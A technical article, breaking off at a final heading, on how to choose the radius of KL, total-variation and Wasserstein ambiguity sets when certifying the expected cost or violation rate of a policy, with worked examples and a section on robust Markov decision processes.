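# Choosing the Radius of Ambiguity Sets When Certifying the Cost of a Policy

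## What the radius does to a certified policy cost

Distributionally robust optimisation is a method for making decisions when the exact probabilities are unknown. It scores each decision by its worst expected result over a set of probability distributions, whereas older methods use a single distribution. *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey by Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), traces the idea to Herbert Scarf's 1958 work on how much stock to order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Much of the newer work instead starts with a distribution estimated from past data and adds every other distribution within a chosen distance of it, called the radius. For an automated system whose mistakes do harm, this gives an upper limit on the expected harm in conditions unlike the recorded ones. The limit depends heavily on the radius, and the data often give little help in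 choosing it.

### Policies, logs and budgets

A policy is a rule that maps observed circumstances to an action, such as a dose for a patient with a given history or a speed for a vehicle in given traffic. Each use of the policy is an episode. The logged data record the circumstances, action and outcome of each of n past episodes. P is the probability distribution behind those records, and C is the cost of one episode. The *policy cost* is the expected value of C when the policy chooses the actions. If C is 1 when an episode breaks a safety rule and 0 otherwise, the policy cost is the violation rate. The *cost budget* is the largest policy cost that the safety constraint permits.

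Often the policy under review has never run, so the analyst has to estimate its cost from data that another policy produced. This is called *off-policy evaluation*, and the standard method is reweighting. Suppose the old policy chose an action one time in four in situations where the new policy would always choose it. The analyst keeps the episodes in which the two policies agree, counts each of them four times, and drops the rest. The method works only if the old policy had some chance of choosing every action the new policy might choose, and if no unrecorded factor influenced both the old policy's choices and the outcomes.

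Ordinary off-policy evaluation also assumes that the environment is the same before and after deployment, as Kallus, Mao and colleagues (2022) note in *Doubly Robust Distributionally Robust Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*. Reweighting corrects for a change of policy but not for a change of environment. Leung, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning for Continuous Treatment with Observational Data*, give two examples of a changed environment. In one, a firm develops an investment strategy on the US stock market and then uses it in the UK. In the other, a rule for dosing the blood thinner warfarin is based on research in older adults and then applied to young ones.

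Q denotes the distribution the policy will face in deployment. *Distributional Robust Batch Contextual Bandits* (Blanchet, Si and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways Q can differ from P, using the example of a retailer that enters Europe with a recommendation policy built on US data. Under *covariate shift*, the mix of customers changes, so that more are old or fewer have degrees. Under *conditional shift*, which the paper calls concept drift, European customers want different things from US customers with the same recorded features, perhaps because privacy law differs. Conditional shift is harder to anticipate because its causes are missing from the records.

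### The ambiguity set and the certificate

The estimate of P that comes out of the logs is the *nominal distribution*. The *ambiguity set* (many authors write "uncertainty set") contains every distribution within distance r of it, and r is the *radius*. For the moment, let the nominal distribution equal P exactly. With D for the distance, the *certificate* is then a conditional statement:

if D(Q, P) ≤ r, then the policy cost under Q is at most the largest policy cost in the set.

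The bound holds whenever Q lies inside the set, because the cost under any member of the set is at most the maximum over the set. So if Q lies inside the set with probability at least 95%, the bound holds with at least that probability. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) uses this argument for radii that a model predicts from features of a dataset.

*Containment* is the event that the true distribution lies inside the ambiguity set. It is sufficient but not necessary for a valid certificate, so if it fails, the argument for the bound no longer applies, but the bound may still hold. For example, a new site might have such different weather, traffic and road markings that its distribution lies far outside any reasonable set, while the policy still violates its constraint in only 4% of episodes there. *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation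 events* (2026) makes the corresponding point about sampling error, that a ball too small to contain the true distribution with any useful probability can still provide the statistical guarantee.

When the radius r is 0, the ambiguity set contains only the nominal distribution, so the certified cost equals the off-policy estimate. When the set contains every distribution over the possible outcomes, the certified cost is the cost of the worst outcome. Rahimian and Mehrotra (2022), in *Frameworks and Results in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe the approach as lying between these two extremes. The radius determines where the certified cost falls between them.

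### Three ways to measure distance

The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* of Q from P is the average, under Q, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

KL(Q, P) = E_Q[log(dQ/dP)].

KL divergence is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. It responds to relative change, so moving a violation rate from 5% to 10% takes 0.0207 nats, while moving it from 50% to 55% takes only 0.005. Hu and Hong (2013), in *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization*, show that if the cost is normally distributed, a radius of r lets its mean rise by up to √(2r) standard deviations. A radius of 0.02 nats therefore allows a rise of 0.2 standard deviations, and 0.2 nats allows about 0.63.

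The KL divergence of Q from P is infinite whenever Q gives positive probability to an outcome that has zero probability under P. A KL ball around the logged data therefore contains no distribution with outcomes absent from the logs. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) uses this to argue against such sets. In safety work, if a log contains no violations, the worst-case violation rate in the KL ball around it is zero at every radius.

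KL is also asymmetric, and Kuhn and colleagues define a separate ambiguity set for each direction. Putting the nominal distribution first, as KL(P, Q), gives the *likelihood ambiguity set*. Its distributions may put weight on outcomes absent from the data, but they must keep some weight on every outcome in the data. With no violations in the log and a radius of 0.0207, this set allows a violation rate of up to about 2%. With a 5% logged rate and a radius of 0.2, it allows up to about 30%, while the usual direction allows up to 23.6%, so a radius in nats is hard to interpret unless the analyst states the direction.

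*Total variation* is the largest difference between the probabilities that Q and P assign to any one event B:

TV(Q, P) = sup over B of |Q(B) − P(B)|.

Total variation distance runs from 0 to 1 and is easy to interpret. Kuhn and colleagues link it to an old model in robust statistics in which a fraction r of the data comes from an arbitrary source, so the contaminated distribution lies within r of the clean one. With a radius of 0.05, a nominal violation rate of 5% becomes a worst-case rate of 10%. The ambiguity set can include outcomes that are impossible under the nominal distribution, although many authors exclude them. Total variation does not account for how similar outcomes are, so replacing dry roads with damp ones counts the same as replacing them with sheet ice.

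The *Wasserstein distance* does have such a notion. Kuhn and colleagues picture the two distributions as piles of sand. A transport plan γ specifies how much sand to move from each place to each other place, and the distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

W(Q, P) = inf over γ of E_γ[d(Z, Z′)],

where d measures how far apart two outcomes are. The radius inherits the unit of d. Suppose a vehicle violates its constraint when it needs 40 metres or more to stop, that 5% of logged episodes do so, that another 5% stop at 39 metres, and that none fall in between. Measured on stopping distance, pushing those last episodes over the line costs 5% of one metre, so a radius of 0.05 metres doubles the violation rate.

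Wasserstein sets can include outcomes missing from the logs, provided they are close enough to recorded ones. If the cost never rises by more than L per unit of distance, the worst case is at most the nominal cost plus L·r. This bound fails for a violation rate, because a cost that jumps from 0 to 1 has no finite L. Choosing d also requires judgement. *Minimax Optimality for Factored Optimal-Transport Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (Luong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) observes that two changes in a patient's state can have the same squared distance but very different clinical consequences, and it lets the user set the cost of each move.

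A radius chosen for one distance does not carry over to another. With a radius of 0.05, a nominal violation rate of 5% can rise to 10% under total variation and to about 13.2% under KL.

Choosing an ambiguity set also requires deciding which variables' distributions may change. Blanchet and colleagues, like Kallus and colleagues, use one KL ball around the joint distribution of covariates and outcomes, so the worst case may combine covariate and conditional shift in any proportion. *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026) puts its ball around the covariate distribution alone, so it does not cover conditional shift. Luong and colleagues give each kind of shift its own radius. For policies that act over many steps, the set can instead surround the transition probabilities between states.

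### Reducing the search to one variable

A KL ball contains infinitely many distributions, yet a formula gives the worst policy cost in it:

worst-case cost = inf over a > 0 of { a·log E[exp(C/a)] + a·r },

with the expectation under P. Hu and Hong derive it as follows. Any Q in the ball is a reweighting of P, so the search can run over the weight L = dQ/dP that each outcome receives. The weights must be non-negative and average to 1. The policy cost under Q becomes E[C·L], and the radius becomes the constraint E[L·log L] ≤ r. The objective is linear in L and the constraint is convex, which is what makes the problem tractable.

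Next, replace the hard limit on divergence with a price of a per nat, and maximise

E[C·L] − a·(E[L·log L] − r).

At a fixed price this has an explicit solution. Setting the derivative to zero makes each outcome's weight proportional to exp(C/a):

L = exp(C/a) / E[exp(C/a)].

Substituting this weight back gives the expression inside the braces. Only the multiplier remains unknown, and its correct value minimizes the expression.

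The reduction works because an outcome's weight depends only on its cost. Favouring one violating episode over another with the same cost would use up divergence without raising the policy cost, so the worst case scales all episodes of equal cost by the same factor. When the penalty on divergence is low, the reweighting strongly favours high-cost outcomes, and as the penalty rises, the weights approach 1.

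The formula is useful for certification because every positive a gives a valid upper bound, so an imprecise numerical search can loosen the certificate but not make it false. It is also useful because the expectation is under P, so the analyst can estimate it from the logs with the reweighting used in off-policy evaluation. Blanchet and colleagues do this for rewards, where the worst case is a minimum and the signs flip, and show that the estimation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

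The formula holds only if E[exp(C/a)] is finite for some a. Hu and Hong prove that if the cost has a heavy right tail under P, as financial losses often do, the worst case is infinite at every positive radius. This cannot happen with a violation rate, because its cost never exceeds 1.

### A 5% violation rate at five radii

Take a policy that violates its constraint in 5% of logged episodes, with a budget of 10%. Because C is either 0 or 1, the worst case multiplies the probability of every violating episode by one factor and that of every other episode by another. Only the new violation rate q is unknown, and the divergence becomes

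KL(q, 0.05) = q·log(q/0.05) + (1 − q)·log((1 − q)/0.95).

The worst-case rate is the value of q above 5% at which this sum equals r. For q = 0.10, the two terms are 0.0693 and −0.0487, which sum to 0.0207. The other rows of the table come from the same equation.

| Radius r (nats) | Worst-case violation rate | Factor on violating episodes | Factor on other episodes | Best value of a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
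| 0.0019 | 6.4% | 1.28 | 0.985 | 3.82 |
| 0.0207 | 10% | 2.00 | 0.947 | 1.34 |
| 0.070 | 15% | 3.00 | 0.895 | 0.83 |
| 0.140 | 20% | 4.00 | 0.842 | 0.64 |
| 0.2 | 23.6% | 4.72 | 0.804 | 0.57 |

The dual formula gives the same answers. Here E[exp(C/a)] is 0.95 + 0.05·exp(1/a). At r = 0.0207, the formula gives 10.3% for a = 1, 10.0% for a = 1.34 and 10.5% for a = 2. The minimum, 10.0%, is the worst case, and the other two values are valid but looser bounds.

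The certified rate rises fastest at small radii, where it is close to 5% + √(2 × 0.05 × 0.95 × r), so its excess over 5% grows with the square root of the radius. A radius of 0.0207 nats adds five percentage points, while a radius nearly ten times as large adds less than nineteen. The policy passes at any radius up to 0.0207 nats, the critical radius, and fails beyond it, so an error of a few hundredths of a nat can decide whether it passes. At r = log 20, about 3.0 nats, the worst case reaches 100% and the certificate is uninformative.

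Hu and Hong also calculate how low the nominal violation rate must be for the worst-case rate to stay within budget. With a budget of 10%, the policy needs a nominal rate of at most 6.29% at a radius of 0.01, 3.13% at 0.05 and 1.66% at 0.1. At a radius of 1 nat, it needs fewer than two violations per million episodes. They also prove that the policy with the lowest nominal violation rate has the lowest worst-case rate at any radius. So when violation rate is the only criterion, the radius affects whether the best policy meets the budget, but not which policy is best.

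### Sampling radius and shift radius

So far the nominal distribution has stood in for P. In practice it differs from P because n is finite, and P differs from Q because conditions change between logging and deployment. A *sampling radius* covers the error from finite data and shrinks towards zero as episodes accumulate. A *shift radius* covers the change from P to Q. More logged data cannot reduce it, because collecting more episodes under the old conditions does not change the distance between P and Q.

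Most confusion about certificates comes from using a guarantee about P where one about Q is needed, or the reverse. The literature uses the same terms and formulas for both, so a reader can easily mistake a guarantee about P for one about Q. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, find that most existing performance guarantees require the radius to vanish as n grows. They argue that the method then guards against overfitting but does not protect against any non-negligible shift.

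In the running example, a thousand logged episodes give a sampling radius of about 0.0019 at 95% confidence and a certified violation rate of 6.4%. With a hundred thousand episodes, the radius falls to about 0.000019 and the certified rate to 5.1%. The calculation is correct in both cases, but it bounds the cost under P. If deployment conditions lie 0.070 nats away from P, the violation rate there can be 15%, and logging more episodes does not change that.

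People also make the opposite, less harmful mistake of assuming that a fixed shift radius covers sampling error too. With fewer than about ninety episodes, sampling error alone can exceed a shift radius of 0.0207.

A certificate for deployment usually needs to allow for both sampling error and a shift in conditions. Wasserstein radii for the two can be added, because the nominal distribution's distance to Q is at most its distance to P plus the distance from P to Q. KL divergence does not satisfy this inequality. Suppose sampling error allows a logged violation rate of up to 6.4%, and conditions then shift by 0.0207 nats. The violation rate can reach 11.9%, which is over budget, even though the policy passes when either allowance is applied alone. Adding the two KL radii gives 10.3%, which understates the worst case.

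Luong and colleagues account for shift and sampling error separately, using fixed radii for shift and confidence penalties that shrink as n grows for sampling error. *Prescriptive Learning of Linear Policies with Feasibility Guarantees for Binary Decision-Making* (2026) uses a single Wasserstein radius for both sampling error and moderate shift, and states that protection holds whenever the test distribution lies inside the set. That condition is correct, but a single radius does not show how much of it is left for shift after accounting for sampling error.

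A certificate can still be useful when the shift radius turns out too small, provided Q is known to lie close to the set. Li and colleagues bound the extra loss in the new environment by a sum of several terms. One of them includes the gap between the best achievable losses in the old and new environments, which the radius does not affect. The term that shrinks as the radius grows is proportional to the distance from Q to the nearest member of the set. By the same reasoning, a cost that rises by at most L per unit of Wasserstein distance can exceed its certified value by no more than L times that distance.

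That knowledge cannot come from the logs. Li and colleagues, citing earlier work, note that reliable learning under arbitrary unknown shifts is generally impossible without information beyond the training sample. They calibrate their radius only after assuming something about the size or direction of the shift. Kallus and colleagues take the radius as a fixed input. Hu and Hong solve the problem for every radius but list the lack of practical guidance on choosing one as a limitation of the KL approach.

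## Setting the radius from the number of samples

If the n logged episodes are independent draws from P, the analyst can use a theorem to calculate the sampling radius r from n and a chosen confidence level, usually 95%. Different theorems give very different radii, because some guarantees cover only a single average and others cover the whole distribution. With a thousand episodes, the policy in the running example can pass its 10% budget comfortably or fail it, depending on the theorem.

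### A radius for one expected cost

Suppose the policy is fixed and only its expected cost matters. In a small KL ball, the weight on each outcome is L = 1 + u, where u is small and averages to zero. The divergence E[L·log L] is then close to E[u²]/2, so the constraint becomes E[u²] ≤ 2r. The rise in expected cost is E[C·u], and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it is at most √(2r) standard deviations of C. So

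worst-case cost ≈ mean cost + √(2r · Var(C)).

Sampling error has the same form. By the central limit theorem, the true mean lies within z·√(Var(C)/n) of the sample mean with a probability that depends on z, and z = 1.96 gives 95%. The two expressions agree when 2r = z²/n. Since the square of a standard normal variable has a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, the rule is

r = (chi-square quantile) / 2n.

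Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016), in *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, prove this for a wide family of divergences and for continuous as well as discrete outcomes. As n grows, the coverage of the resulting interval tends to exactly the chosen level. (They scale their divergences to be twice KL near the centre, so the 2 is missing from their formula.)

The 95% quantile is 3.84, which for a thousand episodes gives the radius of 0.0019 and the certified rate of 6.4% quoted earlier. That rate is nearly equal to the ordinary upper confidence limit, 1.96 standard errors above the estimate. The 95% confidence applies to a two-sided interval, so the upper limit alone holds with 97.5% confidence. Duchi and colleagues show that the 90% quantile, 2.71, is enough for a 95% upper bound, which reduces the radius to 0.00135 and the certified rate to 6.2%.

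In off-policy evaluation, n has to count usable episodes. If the old policy agreed with the new one a quarter of the time in all circumstances, only 250 of a thousand logged episodes are usable. The radius rises to 0.0077 and the certified rate to 7.9%. Correlation between episodes has a similar effect. A thousand episodes that come in batches of ten near-copies carry about as much information as a hundred independent ones, which gives a radius of 0.019 and a certified rate of 9.8%, barely within budget. The theory of Duchi and colleagues extends to dependent data if the dependence fades quickly, but using n = 1,000 without accounting for the dependence gives too small a radius.

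The rule also relies on large samples, which is a problem when violations are rare. If the true rate is 0.1%, a thousand episodes will contain no violations 37% of the time. The certified rate is then zero whatever the radius, so the nominal 95% bound is wrong at least 37% of the time. An exact binomial bound is safer, and gives about 0.3% when a thousand episodes contain no violations.

### A radius for the whole distribution

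An older rule, which Rahimian and Mehrotra attribute to Ben-Tal and co-authors, makes the ball large enough to contain P itself. Suppose outcomes fall into k categories. Near the centre of the ball, 2n times the KL divergence is close to Pearson's statistic, the sum over categories of (observed − expected)²/expected. This statistic approximately follows a chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, because the k frequencies must sum to one. The formula for r stays the same, but the quantile grows with k.

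If the log sorts episodes into 50 combinations of road and weather, each with or without a violation, there are 100 categories. The 95% chi-squared quantile for 99 degrees of freedom is 123.2, so with a thousand episodes the radius must be r = 0.062. The certified violation rate is then about 14%, and the policy fails.

With the same data and policy, sampling error across the 100 frequencies averages about 0.05 nats. Nearly all of it leaves the overall violation rate unchanged, as when the sample has too many wet mornings and too few dry ones. The ball must still be large enough to cover the total error. The worst-case distribution then uses the entire radius to add violations, which no plausible sampling error would do. In the small-radius approximation, the bound is √123.2, or about 11, standard errors above the estimate, although 1.96 would have been enough.

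| What must hold with 95% confidence, n = 1,000 | Radius (nats) | Certified violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound on one policy's cost | 0.00135 | 6.2% |
| Two-sided interval for one policy's cost | 0.0019 | 6.4% |
| Upper bounds for 100 policies at once | 0.0054 | 7.4% |
| Containment of a distribution over 10 categories | 0.0085 | 8.1% |
| Containment of a distribution over 100 categories | 0.062 | 14% |

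When outcomes are continuous, a ball that never contains P can still give a valid certificate. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, point out that a KL ball around the log contains only reweightings of the logged episodes, so it never contains P if P is continuous, as a distribution of stopping distances would be. Yet Duchi and colleagues prove that the cost bound from the same ball reaches its stated confidence in large samples.

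In *Distributionally Robust Optimization using Cost-Aware Ambiguity Sets*, Schuurmans and Patrinos (2023) build on this observation. A ball limits the distance from the data in every direction, but only distributions with a high expected cost can make a cost bound fail. They therefore replace the ball with the set of all distributions under which the expected cost of some reference decision is below a threshold. This set can be much larger than the ball and have the same worst case, so it contains P with higher probability without raising the bound. To set the threshold, they need an upper confidence bound on the reference decision's expected cost under P. Hoeffding's inequality, the simplest they consider, gives 8.9% in the running example and is valid at any sample size, but they prefer a sharper bound based on the ordered costs. So for a single fixed policy, when sampling error is the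 only concern, the ambiguity set adds nothing to a standard confidence bound.

Containment has an advantage when there are many policies or constraints. If P lies in the ball, all bounds computed from it hold at once, including the bound for a policy the analyst picked because it looked best on the same log. The one-average radius does not account for this search. Dividing the 5% error allowance equally among 100 candidate policies raises the radius from 0.00135 to 0.0054, which is still far below 0.062. For a search over a continuous range of policies, Rahimian and Mehrotra cite a result by Lam in which the quantile comes from the maximum of a family of chi-square variables.

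### Wasserstein balls in many dimensions

Because Wasserstein balls also include outcomes missing from the log, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn can obtain containment for continuous distributions too. They require P to have light tails, which it always does if outcomes are bounded. Their radius, for all but small samples, is

r = (log(c₁/α) / (c₂·n))^(1/max(m,2)),

where α is the permitted probability of failure, m is the number of dimensions, and c₁ and c₂ are constants that depend on m and the tails. In one dimension, halving the radius takes four times as much data. In ten dimensions it takes 1,024 times as much.

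The rate is slow because a thousand points scattered through a ten-dimensional cube are far apart, and the typical gap between neighbours shrinks only as n^(−1/10). A continuous P puts mass in the gaps, and any transport plan must move that mass at least as far as the nearest logged point.

If we replace the violation rate with a severity score that averages 0.05 and rises by at most 1 per unit of distance, the certified score is at most 0.05 + r. Ignoring constants, a thousand episodes in ten dimensions give a radius of about 0.50 and a bound of 0.55. A million episodes lower the bound to 0.30. Reducing the radius to 0.05 would take about ten trillion episodes.

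Rahimian and Mehrotra judge radii of this type impractical because the constants can be hard to compute and very conservative when computed. They also present a closed formula by Ji and Lejeune for finite sets of outcomes, which depends only on n, the confidence level and the largest distance between two outcomes. That formula cannot be right at every sample size. If there are 1,000 equally likely outcomes, each at distance 2 from all the others, 1,000 samples miss about 37% of them. At least that share of the mass must then move a distance of 2, so the Wasserstein distance between the empirical and true distributions is at least about 0.74, well above the formula's 95% radius of 0.31.

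*Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning* (2016) avoids the dimensional rate by not requiring the ball to contain P. For a candidate decision, such as a set of regression coefficients, the profile function is the shortest Wasserstein distance from the data to any distribution under which that decision is optimal. The radius is the 95% quantile of this function at the decision that is optimal under P. With 95% confidence, the ball then contains at least one distribution under which that decision is optimal.

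The ambiguity set can be much smaller if it doesn't have to contain the true distribution, only some distribution that has the same optimal decision. A decision is optimal when the derivatives of the expected loss are zero, and these derivatives are averages. Sample averages differ from their true values by order 1/√n in any dimension, and moving every data point slightly can close this gap. The radius therefore shrinks as 1/√n.

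The same idea works for a single expected cost. Suppose the severity score has a standard deviation of 0.1 and rises by 1 per unit along one feature. With a thousand episodes, its sample mean lies within 0.0062 of the true mean at 95% confidence. Moving every episode by 0.0062 along that feature covers this error, so a radius of 0.0062 is enough, and the bound is 0.056 instead of 0.55. As with the chi-square rule, the guarantee applies to large samples and to the quantity the analyst chose beforehand. The method's main use is to set the strength of regularisation in regression without cross-validation.

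### Calibrating on mean and variance

Using a confidence level to set the radius does not necessarily lead to good decisions. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, object that analysts choose 90% or 95% without considering the data or the objective. They use the version of the problem that penalizes divergence, and their parameter δ is the reciprocal of the penalty a in the dual formula, so a larger δ means a larger ball.

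When the number of samples n is large and the robustness parameter δ is small, adding robustness reduces the variance of the out-of-sample reward by an amount roughly proportional to δ, while the loss in mean reward is roughly proportional to δ². A small amount of robustness therefore reduces variance with little loss in mean reward. Further increases in δ sacrifice more mean reward for a smaller reduction in variance.

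One way to choose δ is to use the bootstrap. The analyst draws n episodes with replacement from the data, solves the robust problem on them for a range of δ, and scores each solution on the original data. Repeating this many times gives a mean and variance of the scores for each δ. The analyst plots the means against the variances and picks a δ before the mean starts to worsen steeply.

One test used 50 months of returns between 1968 and 1972 to choose portfolios of ten US industries. The curve suggested a δ between 2 and 5. Confidence levels of 90%, 95% and 99% gave δ values of 30, 31 and 33, all at the very cautious end. Choosing δ to maximise the mean alone gave 0, which removes the robustness. In three later periods running to 1985, the portfolios from the high-confidence sets had low variance but a substantially lower average utility.

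The procedure is good for choosing a decision, but it does not certify the decision's cost. Gotoh and colleagues do not choose δ to make the worst-case value a 95% bound, and the values they prefer correspond to balls that would almost never contain P. Their curve also does not help when the cost is only a violation rate. A 0-or-1 cost has variance q(1 − q), where q is the violation rate, so below 50% a policy with a lower violation rate always has a lower variance too, and there is no trade-off between mean and variance.

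### The radius as a rate of decay

More data can also buy more confidence instead of a smaller radius. Sutter, Krause and Kuhn (2021), in *Robust Generalization despite Distribution Shift via Minimum Discriminating Information*, hold r fixed and study the probability of disappointment, meaning that the true cost exceeds the certified cost. They use the likelihood set, with the nominal distribution first in the KL divergence, and show that this probability falls roughly as

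exp(−r·n).

If the radius r stays fixed as the number of episodes n grows, the risk of a false bound decays exponentially at rate r. At r = 0.01, the factor e^(−rn) is about 1 in 22,000 for a thousand episodes and 1 in 485 million for two thousand. Sutter and colleagues also prove that, within a broad class of bounds, none with this rate of decay is lower in the limit. With a fixed radius, confidence approaches certainty, but the certified cost stays too high no matter how much data arrives. A chi-square radius instead keeps the confidence level constant and lets the certified cost approach the true one.

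For k possible outcomes, the finite-sample guarantee multiplies the exponential by (n + 1)^k. With two outcomes and a thousand episodes, 95% confidence then requires r = 0.0168, and the violation rate certified with the likelihood set is just above 10.0%, so the policy narrowly fails. With 100 outcomes, the radius is 0.69 and the certified rate is about 60%. The bound is this loose because it must hold at every sample size and for every P. Sutter and colleagues describe r as a subjective expression of risk tolerance, which in practice people usually set by cross-validation.

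Sutter and colleagues handle distribution shift by moving the centre of the ball, so their constant radius is not meant to cover the shift. Suppose a medical dataset over-represents elderly men, and the analyst knows that the average age in the target population is between 40 and 45. Among all distributions with such an average, the method takes the one closest in KL divergence to the data and builds the ball around it. In a test on heart disease, they trained a classifier on 20 patients from the oldest fifth of the men and supplied the approximate averages of the full set of 303 patients. At some radii it did about as well as a classifier trained on all the patients. The radius allowed for the noise in 20 records, since the averages supplied the information about the shift. The guarantee applies to the target population only if its distribution is the closest one that matches the known averages.

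### One radius that shrinks and one that stays fixed

*Reliable Off-policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Gao and Zha, 2020) uses the same kind of Wasserstein ball for sampling error and for a changed environment, but treats the two uses separately. It evaluates policies that act over many steps, with one ball for each state. It measures reward, so the certificate is a lower bound.

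For sampling error, the radius is proportional to 1/√n, apart from a logarithmic factor, where n is the number of visits to a state. The policy's lowest and highest rewards over the balls, with a small correction, form a confidence interval for its true reward in the logged environment. The rate does not worsen with dimension because there are finitely many states and actions and the proof concerns only the reward. The radius can still be large. In a machine-maintenance problem with ten states, the formula for 95% confidence gives a radius of about 20% of the largest possible distance after a thousand visits to a state, and about 7% after ten thousand. In simulations with 200 repetitions, the intervals contained the true reward less often than stated when data were scarce, and roughly as often as stated as data accumulated.

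For a changed environment, Wang and colleagues use a shift radius that they keep fixed as n grows. They now estimate the worst reward within that radius of the logged environment, and a separate error term, again of order 1/√n, covers the uncertainty in the estimate. More data therefore makes the estimate of this worst case more precise, but provides no evidence that the future environment lies within the radius.

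In their experiment, they altered the maintenance problem so that a machine left alone stayed in its current condition with probability 0.3 during logging and 0.2 in deployment. They then tuned the radius until the worst-case reward fell below the true reward in deployment. This was a legitimate way to study how the estimate converges, but it required knowing the true reward, which a certificate is supposed to bound when it is unknown. They also kept the difference between logging and deployment small, since a large one would have made the interval too conservative to be useful.

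Rahimian and Mehrotra describe a rule for choosing the radius when the future may not follow the logged distribution. It compares the loss from trusting the nominal distribution too much with the loss from preparing for every possible distribution, and picks the smallest radius at which the two are equal. This radius reflects a choice to weigh the two errors equally, not an estimate of how far conditions will move.

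### Cross-validation on a single environment

An analyst can choose the radius by cross-validation instead of deriving it from theory. This means splitting the log at random, computing a policy or a bound from one part at several radii, and keeping the radius that does best on the other part. Both parts come from P, so the held-out score estimates performance only under P.

An analyst can split the log at random many times and choose the smallest radius at which the violation rate certified from one part covers the rate observed in the other in 95% of splits. With a thousand episodes and a 5% violation rate, equal halves give a radius of roughly 0.005. Holding out a tenth gives roughly 0.012, because the rate among a hundred episodes is noisy. With a hundred thousand episodes, the two radii fall to about 0.00005 and 0.00015. A radius chosen this way measures the noise in the two parts and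 goes to zero as the log grows.

Choosing the radius by the performance of the resulting policy has the same limitation. As n grows, the nominal distribution approaches P, so robustness improves held-out performance less and less, and any radius that worsens the decision will not be chosen. If the violation rate is the only criterion, every radius selects the same policy, so cross-validation cannot distinguish between them.

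A better splitting scheme would not help. Suppose two operators have identical logs with a 5% violation rate. One deploys its vehicles in the city where it collected the data, and the other in a city whose distribution is 0.070 nats away, where the rate can reach 15%. Any rule that computes the radius from the log alone gives both operators the same radius. A radius close to the sampling radius is too small to cover the second operator's shift. A radius of 0.070 covers it, but the first operator's policy then fails certification for a budget it actually meets. Splitting by city or season instead of at random can reveal how much conditions vary, but only if the log already covers several cities or seasons.

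## Radii for policies that act over many steps

So far each episode has involved a single decision. A vehicle makes thousands of decisions on one journey, and each affects the situation it faces next. An analyst can put an ambiguity set around every transition, but a radius that looks negligible for one step can allow a very large rise in cost over a whole episode.

### One ambiguity set for each state and action

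The standard model is the *Markov decision process* (MDP). At each step the system is in one of S states, the policy chooses one of A actions, and the system incurs a cost and moves to a new state. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. The policy cost is the expected sum of the costs at all steps, after multiplying the cost t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is below 1. At γ = 0.99, a cost of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

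A *robust MDP* gives each state-action pair its own ambiguity set of next-state distributions. The certified cost is the policy's highest expected cost when every pair may take any distribution from its set. The choice for one pair doesn't restrict the choices for the others, a property called *rectangularity*. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, compares such a collection of sets to a rectangle, whose height can be chosen freely whatever its width. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) describes rectangularity as protection against an adversary who picks the worst distribution for each pair independently.

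Rectangularity makes the worst case easy to compute. For a fixed policy, Grand-Clément treats the adversary as the decision maker in a second MDP, whose actions are the permitted distributions. The worst-case cost v(s) from state s then satisfies

v(s) = c(s) + γ · max over q of Σ q(s′)·v(s′),

where c(s) is the expected cost of the policy's action in s, and q ranges over the ambiguity set for that action. The analyst starts from any guess for v and applies the right-hand side repeatedly, which multiplies the largest error by at most γ each time. The adversary's best choice in a state does not depend on how the system got there, so letting conditions change during an episode doesn't raise the worst case.

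The drawback of rectangularity is that the adversary can choose the worst case in every state at once. Suppose a journey passes through 20 states, and the estimated violation probability in each has an independent error of the same typical size. These errors partly cancel, so their sum is typically only √20, or about 4.5, times as large as one of them. The adversary instead pushes all 20 probabilities to their upper limits, so the total allowance is 20 times the allowance for one state. Without rectangularity, however, the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently.

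### The L1 radius

Russel and Petrik (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, use the *L1 distance*, which sums the absolute differences between two distributions over all next states. It is twice the total variation distance, so its maximum is 2. A radius of r lets the adversary move a share r/2 of the probability from the least costly next states to the most costly one. The standard radius for a pair that the log contains n times is

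r = √((2/n) · log(S·A·2^S/δ)),

where δ is the permitted probability that any of the sets fails to contain its true distribution.

The formula comes from bounding the probability of a large estimation error. The L1 distance exceeds r only if, for some group of next states, the estimated probability is too high by more than r/2. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of this to exp(−n·r²/2) for one group. There are 2^S groups and S·A state-action pairs, so the chance that any estimate is off by more than r is at most S·A·2^S·exp(−n·r²/2). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for r gives the radius.

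Russel and Petrik's running example has three states and one action. The dataset contains ten transitions from the first state, of which three go to state 1, two to state 2 and five to state 3. At 90% confidence the radius is √(0.2 × log 240), or about 1.05, so the adversary can move more than half of the probability. Reducing the radius to 0.02 would take about 27,400 observations of that state and action.

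The number of visits required grows quickly with the size of the model. With 100 states, five actions and 95% confidence, a thousand visits to every state-action pair give a radius of 0.40. A radius of 0.02 takes about 393,000 visits to each of the 500 pairs, or 196 million transitions. Most of this requirement comes from the factor 2^S. If the analyst knows in advance how the states rank from best to worst, only about S of the groups matter, and the radius after a thousand visits to each pair falls to 0.17. Russel and Petrik include this version mainly to show how much the counting argument adds to the radius.

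### Bayesian sets

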